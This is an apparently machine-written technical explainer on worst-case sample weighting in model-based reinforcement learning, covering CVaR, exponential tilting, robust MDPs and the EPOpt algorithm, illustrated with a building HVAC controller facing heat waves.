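# Worst-case sample weighting in model-based reinforcement learning

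## What is worst-case sample weighting, and why use several learned models?

Worst-case sample weighting is a way of training automatic controllers to work in rare, harsh conditions as well as ordinary ones. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the controller practises mostly in a simulation fitted to recorded data. Ordinary training raises the average reward over all simulated runs, whereas worst-case weighting gives extra influence to the runs, models or conditions in which the controller currently collects the least reward. Its target is often the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

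### A building controller that does well on average

The heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) system of a building makes a good example. Jang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, trained a controller for a one-storey building of about 460 square metres in Sinergym, a package for simulating buildings. Once an hour the controller receives 20 numbers, which make up the state: five describe the weather outside, and the rest include indoor temperature, occupancy and the date. Its action is a pair of thermostat settings, one for heating and one for cooling. The reward is a penalty for electricity and discomfort:

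reward = −0.5 × 0.0001 × (power in watts) − 0.5 × 0.1 × (predicted % of occupants dissatisfied)

The discomfort term counts only when people are in the building and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants exceeds 20%. An hour at 5,000 watts scores −0.25 if everybody is comfortable and −1.75 if 30% of the occupants are dissatisfied.

The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, here a small neural network. The return is the total reward over one run, usually with later rewards discounted: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Standard training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Because this is an average over runs, rare events such as heat waves have little effect on it.

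For example, suppose a five-day heat wave takes up 120 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 1.4%. Policy A incurs a penalty of 1.0 per hour in normal weather and 10 per hour in the heat wave, while policy B incurs 1.1 and 3 (the penalty is the negative of reward, and discounting is left out). Over the year, A averages 1.123 per hour and B averages 1.126. Standard training would therefore select A by a small margin, even though its penalty is more than three times B's during the heat wave, when people most need cooling. If the training year contains no heat wave, A's advantage grows to 0.1 per hour, and the data contain no evidence of its poor performance in extreme heat.

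Training years often contain little extreme weather, partly by design. Building simulations often run on a "typical meteorological year", a file of hourly weather. Cal-Adapt's *Typical Meteorological Year 8760s* (2024), a guide from a Californian climate-data service, describes how to make one from about 30 years of weather by choosing the January closest to the long-run distribution, doing the same for the other months, and joining the twelve together. Sunshine carries half the weight in the choice and daily maximum temperature only 5%. The result can still contain hot days, but Cal-Adapt lists extreme heat among the uses for which the files are inappropriate. NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, likewise warned in its 2008 manual for an earlier set of such files that they do not suit the design of systems for worst-case conditions. Sinergym's documentation page, *Environments*,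 nevertheless shows its "hot" climate running on one of those earlier files, from an air base in Arizona, which is a reasonable choice for comparing average energy use but a poor one for finding out what happens in a heat wave.

Averages can hide problems in real buildings too. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a model-based controller ran the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. It saved 20.9% of heating energy relative to a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%). But it also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, once soon after the start and twice midway through. As far as the experiment shows, extreme weather did not cause these reports, and the savings figure does not reflect them.

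### The model-based training loop

Why bring in a model at all? A real building yields one hour of experience per hour, and methods that learn only from direct interaction can need years or decades of it, as Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026), in *Counter-Dyna*, point out. A learned dynamics model stretches the data. It is a function, usually a neural network, fitted to records of what happened: given the current state and action, it predicts the next state. The training loop in *Counter-Dyna* follows a scheme called Dyna, which in outline goes like this:

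1. The current policy runs the building for a while, and the algorithm stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. The algorithm fits the dynamics model to everything stored so far.
3. It picks a stored moment at random and starts the model there. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, the policy chooses again, and so on. One such simulated run is a rollout.
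4. It updates the policy on the real and simulated experience together.
5. The improved policy goes back to the building, and the loop repeats.

Rollouts are usually short because each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. With this loop, Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues needed five simulated weeks of interaction with a detailed building simulation, while earlier model-based work on buildings had needed 6 to 12 months.

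Five weeks of data cover only five weeks of weather, which is a problem for anyone worried about extremes. A more data-efficient method reaches a good average sooner, and may well do so before the first heat wave. One option is to retrain or fine-tune when the weather changes, but *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on transferring HVAC controllers between climates, notes that such methods need interaction in the new conditions and offer limited guarantees once the weather leaves the training range.

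The model in *Counter-Dyna* predicts only the indoor temperature and the reward. Weather, electricity prices and the time of day come from the record, because the heat pump can't affect them. An engineer can therefore swap a hotter week into a rollout without refitting the model, though its predictions may not be accurate for that week.

### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

A policy trained against a single learned model tends to exploit that model's mistakes. If the network wrongly predicts that cooling the building at dawn is nearly free, training will push the policy towards cooling at dawn, and the simulated return will look excellent. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) calls this model exploitation and expresses it as a gap, where the true return may fall short of the return in the model by up to some amount C. C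 depends on how inaccurate the model's predictions are where the policy uses them.

Nobody can measure that departure directly, because the true dynamics are unknown. Fitting several models to the same data gives a stand-in. The standard construction, the probabilistic ensemble, became popular through PETS, an algorithm that Chua, Calandra and colleagues presented in 2018 in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They found five networks enough for all their experiments. The members come to differ in two ways:

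- Each network starts from different random weights, so fitting takes each one to a somewhat different solution.
- Each network gets its own resampled data set. From N records the algorithm draws N times with replacement, so some records appear more than once and roughly 37% do not appear at all.

Each member of the ensemble predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. Training favors members that assign high probability to the observed next state, so it heavily penalizes a member that predicts a tiny variance when its mean is far from that state.

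The two outputs line up with two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself: people open windows, sensors are noisy, and no amount of data will remove that. The predicted variances capture it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would vanish if the data were unlimited. It appears as disagreement between the members' means. For a single number such as indoor temperature, with each member counting equally, the total splits cleanly:

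total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose five models predict the indoor temperature an hour ahead, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C (these numbers are also invented). On a 31 °C afternoon, which is common in the training data, their means are 24.1, 24.0, 24.2, 24.1 and 24.1 °C. The spread of the means is under 0.1 °C, and nearly all the uncertainty is aleatoric. On a 45 °C afternoon, which is absent from the training data, the means are 24.6, 25.9, 27.3, 25.1 and 26.6 °C. Their spread is about 1 °C, five times the standard deviation that any single model predicts. Each model still predicts 0.2 °C, so the added uncertainty is visible only when the models are compared.

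Disagreement among the networks is only a proxy for their error. Frauenknecht and colleagues use it on the assumption that the networks are flexible enough to fit the true dynamics, and five networks that make the same mistake can agree on a wrong answer. The predicted variances are even less reliable far from the data, where Chua and colleagues warn that they take arbitrary values.

Still, modelling both kinds of uncertainty paid off in the PETS experiments. In three of the four simulated tasks, ensembles of probabilistic networks performed best, with single probabilistic networks and ensembles of deterministic networks behind them and a lone deterministic network last. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS matched a leading model-free algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, with an eighth of the data. (PETS trains no policy network. At every step it searches for a good sequence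 of actions in the models, carries out the first one and searches again. Most of the methods of interest here use the ensemble to train a policy instead.)

*Multi-zone HVAC Control with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an ensemble of networks to control a multi-zone building, because a single flexible network is liable to extrapolate wrongly outside its training data. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) instead estimates epistemic uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions include an estimate of their own uncertainty.

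### Three things that can carry the weight

With several models and several weather records, the training algorithm has a grid of simulated runs to work with. Here is a small one, with made-up returns for one policy:

| | Mild week | Hot week | Heat wave | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | −10 | −14 | −30 | −18 |
| Model B | −12 | −15 | −27 | −18 |
| Model C | −20 | −34 | −60 | −38 |
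| Average | −14 | −21 | −39 | |

Ordinary training treats the nine rollouts alike. An algorithm that weights rollouts does so cell by cell. If it keeps the worst third, it trains on model C's heat wave (−60), model C's hot week (−34) and model A's heat wave (−30), regardless of why those runs went badly. In a noisy simulation, each cell would hold many rollouts, and some would fall in the worst third by chance.

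Weighting whole models means comparing the rows. Model C has by far the lowest average, so the policy now trains more in model C, including in its mild weeks. This prepares the policy for the possibility that the building itself is worse than the other models predict, for example because its cooling is weaker.

Weighting conditions means comparing the columns, so the policy trains on more heat waves in all three models. Conditions include both the state at the start of a rollout, such as a building already hot at noon, and what happens during it. Weighting conditions is the most direct way to tackle the heat-wave problem, but it only works if the record contains a heat wave, because reweighting the recorded weeks can't create one.

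*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines these choices by weighting at two levels. Within rollouts, its algorithm shifts probability towards next states from which the policy's expected return is low. Across models, it samples more often from those in which the policy performs badly, but limits how far the weights can move from their starting values, which keeps it from concentrating on a single model.

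Row-wise weighting makes sense only if each simulated run uses the same ensemble member from beginning to end, because only then does the run yield a score for one model. One version of PETS works this way. The other draws a new member at every step, so its runs can't be attributed to any one model.

### How this differs from domain randomisation

Domain randomisation, an older idea than sample weighting, draws the simulator's parameters at random for each training run so that the policy cannot depend on one exact setting. In its plain, uniform form, every value in a chosen range is equally likely. Jang and colleagues used this form as a baseline, drawing shifts in five weather variables (temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine) uniformly between set lower and upper bounds.

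Uniform sampling does not depend on how well the policy performs, so a setting the policy already handles well comes up as often as one in which it still fails. Someone also has to choose the bounds of the range. Settings that are sampled equally often can still differ in difficulty. Kim and Sreenath found that a simulated walking robot's returns dropped near the edges of the training range, even though training had covered the range. Worst-case weighting uses the same varied simulations but shifts training towards those where the current policy scores lowest, so the weights have to change as the policy improves.

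Randomising a simulator's parameters during training can make a controller perform better when the dynamics change, but worse under nominal conditions. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) varied 25 parameters of a simulated thermal zone, including its insulation, internal mass and heat pump, and compared the resulting controller with one trained on a single fixed zone. The randomised controller's cost was 8.7% higher under the nominal conditions of that fixed zone, but 51.4% lower on a zone with different dynamics. These figures come from a preliminary training run and one sampled zone, so their exact sizes are tentative.

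They are also not evidence for worst-case weighting. Boitel and Zhang's sampling scheme favours parameter settings that are physically plausible, that training has seldom visited, and where the policy's return is high. Favouring high returns is the opposite of worst-case weighting. The experiment supports training on varied buildings, but it doesn't show whether the hard ones should count for more.

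### Two different things called an ensemble

In this literature, "ensemble" can mean a set of physics simulators or a set of learned models. Kim and Sreenath use simulators with hand-written equations, which differ in parameters such as mass and friction. They state that the simulators are deterministic and represent a range of plausible dynamics, and that randomness in the environment is outside the paper's scope. In PETS, the members are networks fitted to data. The same is true of RAMBO, an offline method from 2022 that trains against pessimistic versions of its own models. According to *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of robust reinforcement learning algorithms, RAMBO adjusts its learned ensemble to lower the estimated value of what the policy does, while a second term keeps the ensemble close to the data.

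This difference affects how to interpret a bad row in the table. If model C is a hand-built simulator, it represents a building with, say, a weak compressor. Its physics are as sound as those of models A and B, so the only question is whether such a building is likely enough to worry about. The spread between the members reflects the ranges an engineer chose, and more data from the real building will not shrink it unless somebody narrows those ranges.

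If model C is a fitted network, its prediction of a terrible heat wave may be accurate or badly wrong. The members of a learned ensemble disagree where data are scarce, as they are for heat waves. Putting extra weight on the worst member there may mean training on the one with the largest extrapolation error. A gain from weighting simulators with different friction coefficients is therefore weak evidence that the same weighting will help with five networks fitted to a few weeks of data. Hand-built simulators are not always an option, though. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that writing one that is both fast and accurate takes a lot of engineering and is sometimes impossible, for example where robots make complicated contact with objects.

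## What objective does weighting the worst samples optimise?

When bad runs get extra weight, training maximises the average return under altered probabilities that make those runs more likely. The objective depends on how far these probabilities may move from the original ones.

### Mean, minimum and tail average

Take an ensemble of five equally likely models. They may be hand-built simulators or fitted networks, since the mathematics is the same for both. Two policies have these expected returns in them (the numbers are invented):

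| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Worst 40% | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 73 | 40 | 20 |
| Policy B | 75 | 75 | 74 | 70 | 60 | 70.8 | 65 | 60 |

Policy A ranks above B on the mean, which gives each model a weight of one fifth (73 to 70.8), but below B on the strict minimum, which counts only the worst model (20 to 60). The minimum is a severe training objective. A policy that returned 61 in all five models would rank above B, although its average is almost 10 points lower, and one badly fitted model can determine which policy ranks higher.

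CVaR lies between the two. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the expected return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, those where the return G is no higher than its α-quantile. At α = 0.4 these are the worst two of the five models, so A scores 40 and B scores 65. At α = 1 CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the minimum. In this example B has the higher CVaR at every α below about 0.91, so even a slight aversion to bad outcomes reverses the choice. Greenberg and colleagues report that α usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.05 in practice.

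That definition runs into trouble when α cuts through an outcome. At α = 0.3 the tail should hold one and a half models. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use a form that covers this case too:

CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds z, of z − (1/α) × E[max(z − G, 0)]

For policy A at α = 0.3, the best threshold is z = 60. Only model 5 falls short of it, by 40, so the mean shortfall is 8 and CVaR is 60 − 8/0.3 = 33.3. Averaging model 5 at full weight and model 4 at half weight gives the same number.

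The objective also depends on what counts as an outcome. Each entry in the table is an expected return, which averages out the randomness within a model, so the tail average guards only against having the wrong model. If the outcomes are single rollouts, returns in the tail can come from either a wrong model or bad luck. Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that robust methods usually take the expectation within each candidate model, which suits a policy that will run many times but doesn't account for how badly any one run may go.

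### The adversary behind the tail average

CVaR has an equivalent definition, its dual form, in which an adversary (an imaginary opponent) tampers with the probabilities. Outcome i has original probability pᵢ and return Gᵢ. The adversary multiplies each pᵢ by a weight ξᵢ so as to make the average return as low as possible:

CVaR = the smallest possible Σ pᵢ ξᵢ Gᵢ, where every ξᵢ lies between 0 and 1/α, and Σ pᵢ ξᵢ = 1

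Because the weights must average 1, the altered probabilities still sum to 1. For policy A at α = 0.4, no weight can exceed 2.5. The adversary therefore raises the probabilities of models 5 and 4, the two worst, from 0.2 to 0.5 each, which leaves none for the other three. The average is then 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40. Any other permitted choice would shift probability from these two models to better ones and raise the average.

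Maximising CVaR therefore means looking for the policy that does best after the adversary responds. This also justifies training on the worst samples, because if the adversary's best response is unique, a tiny change in the policy changes the worst-case average at the same rate as if the weights were fixed. An algorithm can therefore alternate between finding the weights for the current policy and improving the policy under them, as EPOpt does with tail averages and Kim and Sreenath's RAPO does with smoother weights.

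### From reweighted runs to altered models

So far the adversary has only reweighted outcomes. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that this amounts to altering the model that produced them. (They work with costs, so their bad tail is the upper one; the version here is for returns.)

A simulated run is a chain of random transitions, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities. Now let the adversary multiply the transition probability at step t by a factor δₜ, as long as the altered probabilities at each step still sum to 1. The probability of the whole run changes by the product δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T. Chow and colleagues impose one limit: on no run may this product exceed a budget η. They then show that

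worst expected return over all such altered models = CVaR at α = 1/η

The proof is short. Call the product ξ. It is never negative, it averages 1 over runs because the altered probabilities still sum to 1, and it never exceeds η. These are the conditions in the dual form of CVaR, with η in place of 1/α. In the other direction, one can split any permitted weighting of whole runs into a factor for each step. (The factors may have to depend on everything that has happened in the run so far, which the notation in the paper leaves out.)

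A policy that maximises its average return over the worst 5% of runs also maximises its lowest expected return across all altered models that make no run more than 20 times as likely. Suppose a simulated compressor has a 2% chance of tripping in any hour. For a run where it trips in two particular hours, an altered model could make the first trip four times as likely and the second five times as likely. It could not make both trips 20 times as likely, because the factors multiply along the run. With an ensemble, drawing a model at the start of the run is one more random step, and the same limit covers it.

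Reweighting multiplies each run's probability, so a run with zero probability stays at zero. The guarantee therefore does not cover faults that the simulator can never produce, whatever the value of α. For example, a deterministic simulator with fixed weather and a deterministic policy has only one possible run, so reweighting has no effect.

Chow and colleagues also tried the idea on a hand-built grid of 64 by 53 cells, where a vehicle had to reach a goal past 80 obstacles and 5% of its moves went astray. They trained one policy for the mean and another for CVaR at α = 0.11 on the original map, then ran both 400 times on maps in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving by one cell. The policy trained for the mean failed more than 120 times, while the CVaR policy failed only 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1). The theorem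 doesn't cover this test, since a moved obstacle causes collisions that had probability zero on the original map, but the CVaR policy took slightly longer routes and the extra clearance seems to have helped.

The same paper proposed an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR, but later work found a flaw in it. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, the standard exact method, which works backwards from the end of a run and picks the best action in each state given the best actions later on. Chow and colleagues added the tail fraction to the state, because the adversary's weights at one step change how much of the tail remains for the next. Hau and colleagues showed that this gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy but can fail when searching for the best one. The search picks the best action in each state for whatever tail fraction the adversary has assigned there, whereas a real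 policy must be fixed before the adversary chooses. In their counterexample, at α = 0.5, the computed value is higher than any policy can achieve, and a finer grid of tail fractions does not fix it. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, constructed a problem in which no single policy is optimal for every starting tail fraction. These results don't affect the equivalence between CVaR and altered models, or methods that sample whole runs and average the worst, which don't use this step-by-step decomposition.

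### Exponential tilting

A tail average has a hard edge. An outcome just inside the tail gets full weight and one just outside gets none, however similar the two are. A smoother objective drops the limit on individual weights and instead limits how far the new distribution as a whole may lie from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new probabilities are wᵢ, it is

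KL = Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ / pᵢ)

with natural logarithms. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows as w piles up on outcomes that p makes unlikely. The adversary now minimises Σ wᵢ Gᵢ while keeping KL within a budget κ. Kim and Sreenath derive the solution as follows:

1. Attach a price λ to the divergence and a price μ to the requirement that the weights sum to 1, and minimise Σ wᵢ Gᵢ + λ(KL − κ) + μ(Σ wᵢ − 1).
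2. Set the derivative with respect to each wᵢ to zero, which gives Gᵢ + λ(log(wᵢ / pᵢ) + 1) + μ = 0.
3. Solve for wᵢ. It is proportional to pᵢ × exp(−Gᵢ/λ). Writing β for 1/λ and rescaling so that the weights sum to 1 gives wᵢ = pᵢ exp(−βGᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−βGⱼ).
4. Raise β from zero until KL reaches κ. The divergence never falls as β rises, because its slope is β times the variance of the returns under the new weights, so a simple search finds the right value.

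This is exponential tilting. At β = 0 the weights are the original probabilities, and as β grows they concentrate on the worst outcome. For policy A, the objectives compare like this:

| Objective | Weight on 100 | on 95 | on 90 | on 60 | on 20 | Weighted mean | KL | Effective models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 73 | 0 | 5 |
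| Tilting, β = 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 52 | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1.61 | 1 |

The last column is 1 / Σ wᵢ², a common measure of how many equally weighted models would carry the same amount of information. Tilting, unlike CVaR, gives every model some weight, but nearly half the weight still falls on model 5.

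The same β gives different amounts of robustness for different policies. Policy B's returns lie close together, so tilting them with β = 0.02 barely changes the weights: the divergence is 0.007 and the weighted mean is 70.1. For B's divergence to reach the budget of 0.22, β has to rise to about 0.10, and the weighted mean is then 66.7, still well above A's 52. Unlike α and κ, β also depends on the units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the weights as multiplying β by ten.

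An algorithm can nevertheless fix β and do without a budget. The adversary then pays for divergence instead of facing a limit, and the policy maximises

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]

For small β, this is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Policy A's variance is 896, so the approximation gives 73 − 8.96, or about 64, while the exact value is 62.9. Tilting therefore penalises spread, most heavily on the bad side.

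Taking the plain minimum uses far more of the divergence budget than it seems to. With m equally likely samples, the minimum puts probability 1 on an outcome that had probability 1/m, so its divergence is 1 × log(1 / (1/m)) = log m, which is 1.61 for 5 samples and 4.6 for 100. Kim and Sreenath use this to argue against taking the minimum over sampled next states, because the minimum breaks the constraint it is supposed to enforce unless the budget is at least log m. Increasing the number of samples from 50 to 100 also adds 0.69 to the implied budget, which makes the algorithm more cautious even if nobody intended that.

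A finite ensemble also limits the range of useful budgets. With K equally likely models, the divergence never exceeds log K. For five models, a budget κ of 1.61 or more therefore doesn't constrain the adversary, which can put all the weight on one model. Kim and Sreenath describe the divergence as growing without bound as β increases, which can happen when the possible next states form a continuum.

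Hau and colleagues define entropic value at risk as the worst average within a KL budget of log(1/α), where α is the tail fraction. Every weighting that CVaR permits also fits this budget, because if no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely, the average log-ratio can't exceed log(1/α). The entropic version is therefore at least as pessimistic as CVaR at the same α, even though its weights are smoother. For policy A at α = 0.4, the budget is 0.92 and the tilted average is about 30, against 40 for CVaR, because tilting can raise model 5's weight to about 0.81, while CVaR caps it at 0.5.

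### Robust Markov decision processes

Much of the theory of robust control starts with a set of possible models. The standard mathematical description of a control problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and a probability distribution over next states for every state and action. A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a set of possible alternatives, called an ambiguity set. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return under the worst member of that set.

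This is very hard in general. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents a proof that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general method. The proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, which is to decide whether a network of one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. It then turns this into a worst-case evaluation where the policy earns a reward only in the starting town, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible. A constraint links the transitions out of all the towns, and under it the adversary can achieve the lowest conceivable return exactly when such a round trip exists. An efficient way to find the worst-case return would therefore also solve the round-trip problem efficiently.

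The difficulty comes from that link between states. Most work removes it by assuming rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the transitions out of each state without regard to its choices elsewhere. In the most common version, called sa-rectangularity, it chooses separately for every pair of state and action. The problem then breaks up into small ones, and the value v(s) of a state s satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming:

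v(s) = max over actions a of [ min over permitted P of Σ P(s′) × (r + γ v(s′)) ]

Here P is a probability distribution over next states s′, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for v multiplies the error by at most γ each time. The best policy needs only the current state to choose an action.

Under a milder version, s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses one joint response to all the actions available in a state. The best policy may then have to randomise, so that the adversary cannot tailor its response to a single action. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the optimal policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

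A rectangular adversary could formally pick its transitions once and keep them. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares this fixed adversary with one that chooses again at every step based on the history so far. In an ordinary robust MDP with sa-rectangularity, both adversaries lead to the same result, so the policy in effect prepares for one that chooses again at every step.

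That opponent is too strong for most physical systems. Suppose an ensemble has two models of a building, one with weak cooling in the morning and the other with weak cooling in the afternoon. A policy loses 10 points a day in a real building that matches either model, but an adversary that can switch models at noon makes it lose 20. Grand-Clément's test for rectangularity is that no parameter may affect the transitions out of two different states. A robot's mass or a building's insulation affects the transitions out of every state. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that the same coupling appears when engineers estimate a model's parameters jointly from data, so learned models can have this problem too.

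*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) likewise notes that sa-rectangularity may make policies overly conservative, and lists s-rectangularity and a version based on a few shared factors as attempts to relax it. Kim and Sreenath assume sa-rectangularity in their theory, but in their walking-robot tests they hold mass, friction and the other parameters fixed throughout each run. They acknowledge that this is a weaker kind of uncertainty than the theory allows.

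### One budget for the run or one for each step

The same problem arises with CVaR, which an algorithm can apply once to the return of a whole run or separately at every step. Rigter gives an example with two steps. At each step, transition A or transition B occurs with equal probability, so there are four equally likely runs. The worst two have total costs of 2 and 4, so CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.5 is 3. Applying CVaR at each step with α = 0.5 assumes the worse transition both times, which gives 4. CVaR of the total cost would reach 4 only at α = 0.25.

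The allowances multiply across steps. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double the probability of a bad transition, so over ten steps it can make a run 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. A whole-run α of about 0.001 would set the same limit. Someone who picked α = 0.5 as a moderate setting may therefore be training for something close to the worst run in a thousand. A controller that acts once an hour takes 120 steps in a five-day heat wave, and over that many steps even α = 0.9 allows a total ratio of about 310,000. KL budgets add instead of multiplying, but 0.1 per step still permits a total of 12 over those 120 steps, which is close to log(310,000) ≈ 12.6.

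These figures are upper limits. The adversary can use the whole allowance only if every step offers a bad transition to exaggerate, and in a building where little is random from hour to hour, it may use only a little. Still, the limit depends on the length of the run, not on any judgement about how likely the bad runs are. Chow and colleagues make the same criticism of rectangular sets, which let the worst happen at every step, whereas their own budget has to last for the whole run. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025), which generates entire low-return runs with a learned model, also sets its budget for the whole run.

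An advantage of per-step budgets is that the policy's standard for acceptable risk stays the same throughout the run. With CVaR of the whole run, the best action can depend on how the run has gone so far. After a very good morning, the run may be certain to stay out of the worst 5%, so nothing that happens in the afternoon affects the objective, whereas after a bad morning every further loss counts in full. As Rigter explains, the best policy for a whole-run objective therefore generally needs some memory, while one that applies its risk measure at each step can act on the current state alone.

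An algorithm that has to work step by step can limit the compounding by choosing α to suit the length of the run. A whole-run α of 0.05 limits the total ratio to 20. To stay within that limit, the per-step α should be at least about 0.74 for a run of ten steps, or about 0.975 for 120 steps.

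## How do training algorithms choose and apply the weights?

Much of this work descends from EPOpt, a 2016 algorithm that weights whole rollouts. It gives full weight to each rollout in the worst fraction α and ignores the rest. RAPO, from April 2026, applies smooth exponential weights at two levels. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second neural network to disrupt the agent instead of using a weighting formula.

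### EPOpt keeps the worst tenth

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained policies for simulated robots, among them the hopper, a flat one-legged robot with three motorised joints. Their ensemble is a probability distribution over the parameters of a physics simulator. For the hopper, torso mass follows a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9, and ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia vary in the same way. With α = 0.1, one iteration goes like this:

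1. Draw 240 sets of parameters from the distribution. Each set defines one simulator.
2. Run the current policy once in each simulator, for up to 1,000 steps, and record the return.
3. Find the α-quantile of the 240 returns, the value that separates the worst 24 from the rest.
4. Discard the other 216 rollouts.
5. Update the policy on the 24 that remain. Rajeswaran and colleagues use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy, but other methods that learn from batches of rollouts would fit here too.

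In the dual form of CVaR, this gives 24 rollouts the maximum weight of 1/α = 10 and the others a weight of zero. (Training begins with α = 1 because starting with a small α made learning unstable.) The weights don't carry over to the next iteration, which draws from the same distribution, so a hard simulator gains influence only because the good rollouts are dropped from the batch. The method is simple, but nine tenths of the rollouts are used only to find the threshold.

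The policy-gradient update in step 5 makes the actions in a rollout more or less likely in proportion to a score. If that score is the raw return, the update makes the actions in every hopper rollout with a positive return more likely, even if the robot soon fell over. Ordinary training can use raw returns because better rollouts have a larger effect, but EPOpt has discarded the better rollouts. In the exact gradient of CVaR, each retained rollout's score is its return minus the α-quantile. With a quantile of 1,600, a return of 1,500 scores −100 and a return of 400 scores −1,200, so the update makes the actions in both rollouts less likely, with a stronger effect on the second.

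EPOpt subtracts a slightly different quantity, a baseline that estimates the expected return from each point in a run. The algorithm fits this baseline to the retained rollouts only. The justification for this version is mostly empirical. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy for 100 iterations on all rollouts and then switched to α = 0.1. Without the baseline, performance fell very quickly after the switch.

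### A bad model or bad luck

Rajeswaran and colleagues state their objective as maximising the average return over the share α of models in which the policy's *expected* return is lowest. But the algorithm never estimates a model's expected return. It runs one rollout in each simulator, and step 3 ranks those single returns. A rollout's return can be low because the torso is heavy, because the robot started in an awkward position, or because the random noise the policy adds to its actions made the robot stumble.

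As an invented example, suppose 24 of the 240 simulators are hard, with an expected return of 2,000, while the other 216 have an expected return of 3,000. Chance adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 500 to each rollout's return. Of the 24 rollouts that EPOpt keeps, about 15 will come from hard simulators and 9 from ordinary ones that had a bad run. Averaging ten rollouts per simulator would cut the standard deviation to about 160 and separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it would take ten times as much computation.

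So in practice EPOpt comes closer to maximising the tail average over single runs, and the noisier the environment, the more of the training batch consists of runs that were merely unlucky. This probably mattered little on the hopper by the end of training. Within a given simulator, the finished policy's 10th-percentile return was nearly equal to its mean, so luck had little effect. It might matter more in a building where people open windows at random.

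### Updating the ensemble with real data

EPOpt has a second half, which changes the distribution in step 1. After training a policy on the current ensemble, the algorithm runs it for one episode in the target system, the one where the policy will eventually have to work. It then draws many candidate parameter sets and applies Bayes' rule:

weight of candidate p ∝ P(recorded run | p) × prior(p) / (probability of drawing p)

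The first factor multiplies together, over the time steps, the probability of each recorded next state if p were the true parameters. The last two factors form an importance weight, which corrects for drawing the candidates from a distribution other than the prior. The algorithm then fits a new bell curve to the weighted candidates and trains the policy again.

A single episode can shift the distribution a long way, because the probabilities of its transitions multiply. Suppose a torso mass of 9 makes each recorded transition just 1% more probable than a mass of 6 does. Over 1,000 steps, the recorded run is then 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as probable under the heavier torso. This calculation assumes the simulator's noise model is accurate. If the simulator makes the same small error at every step, that error compounds too, and the update can concentrate the distribution on the wrong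 parameters.

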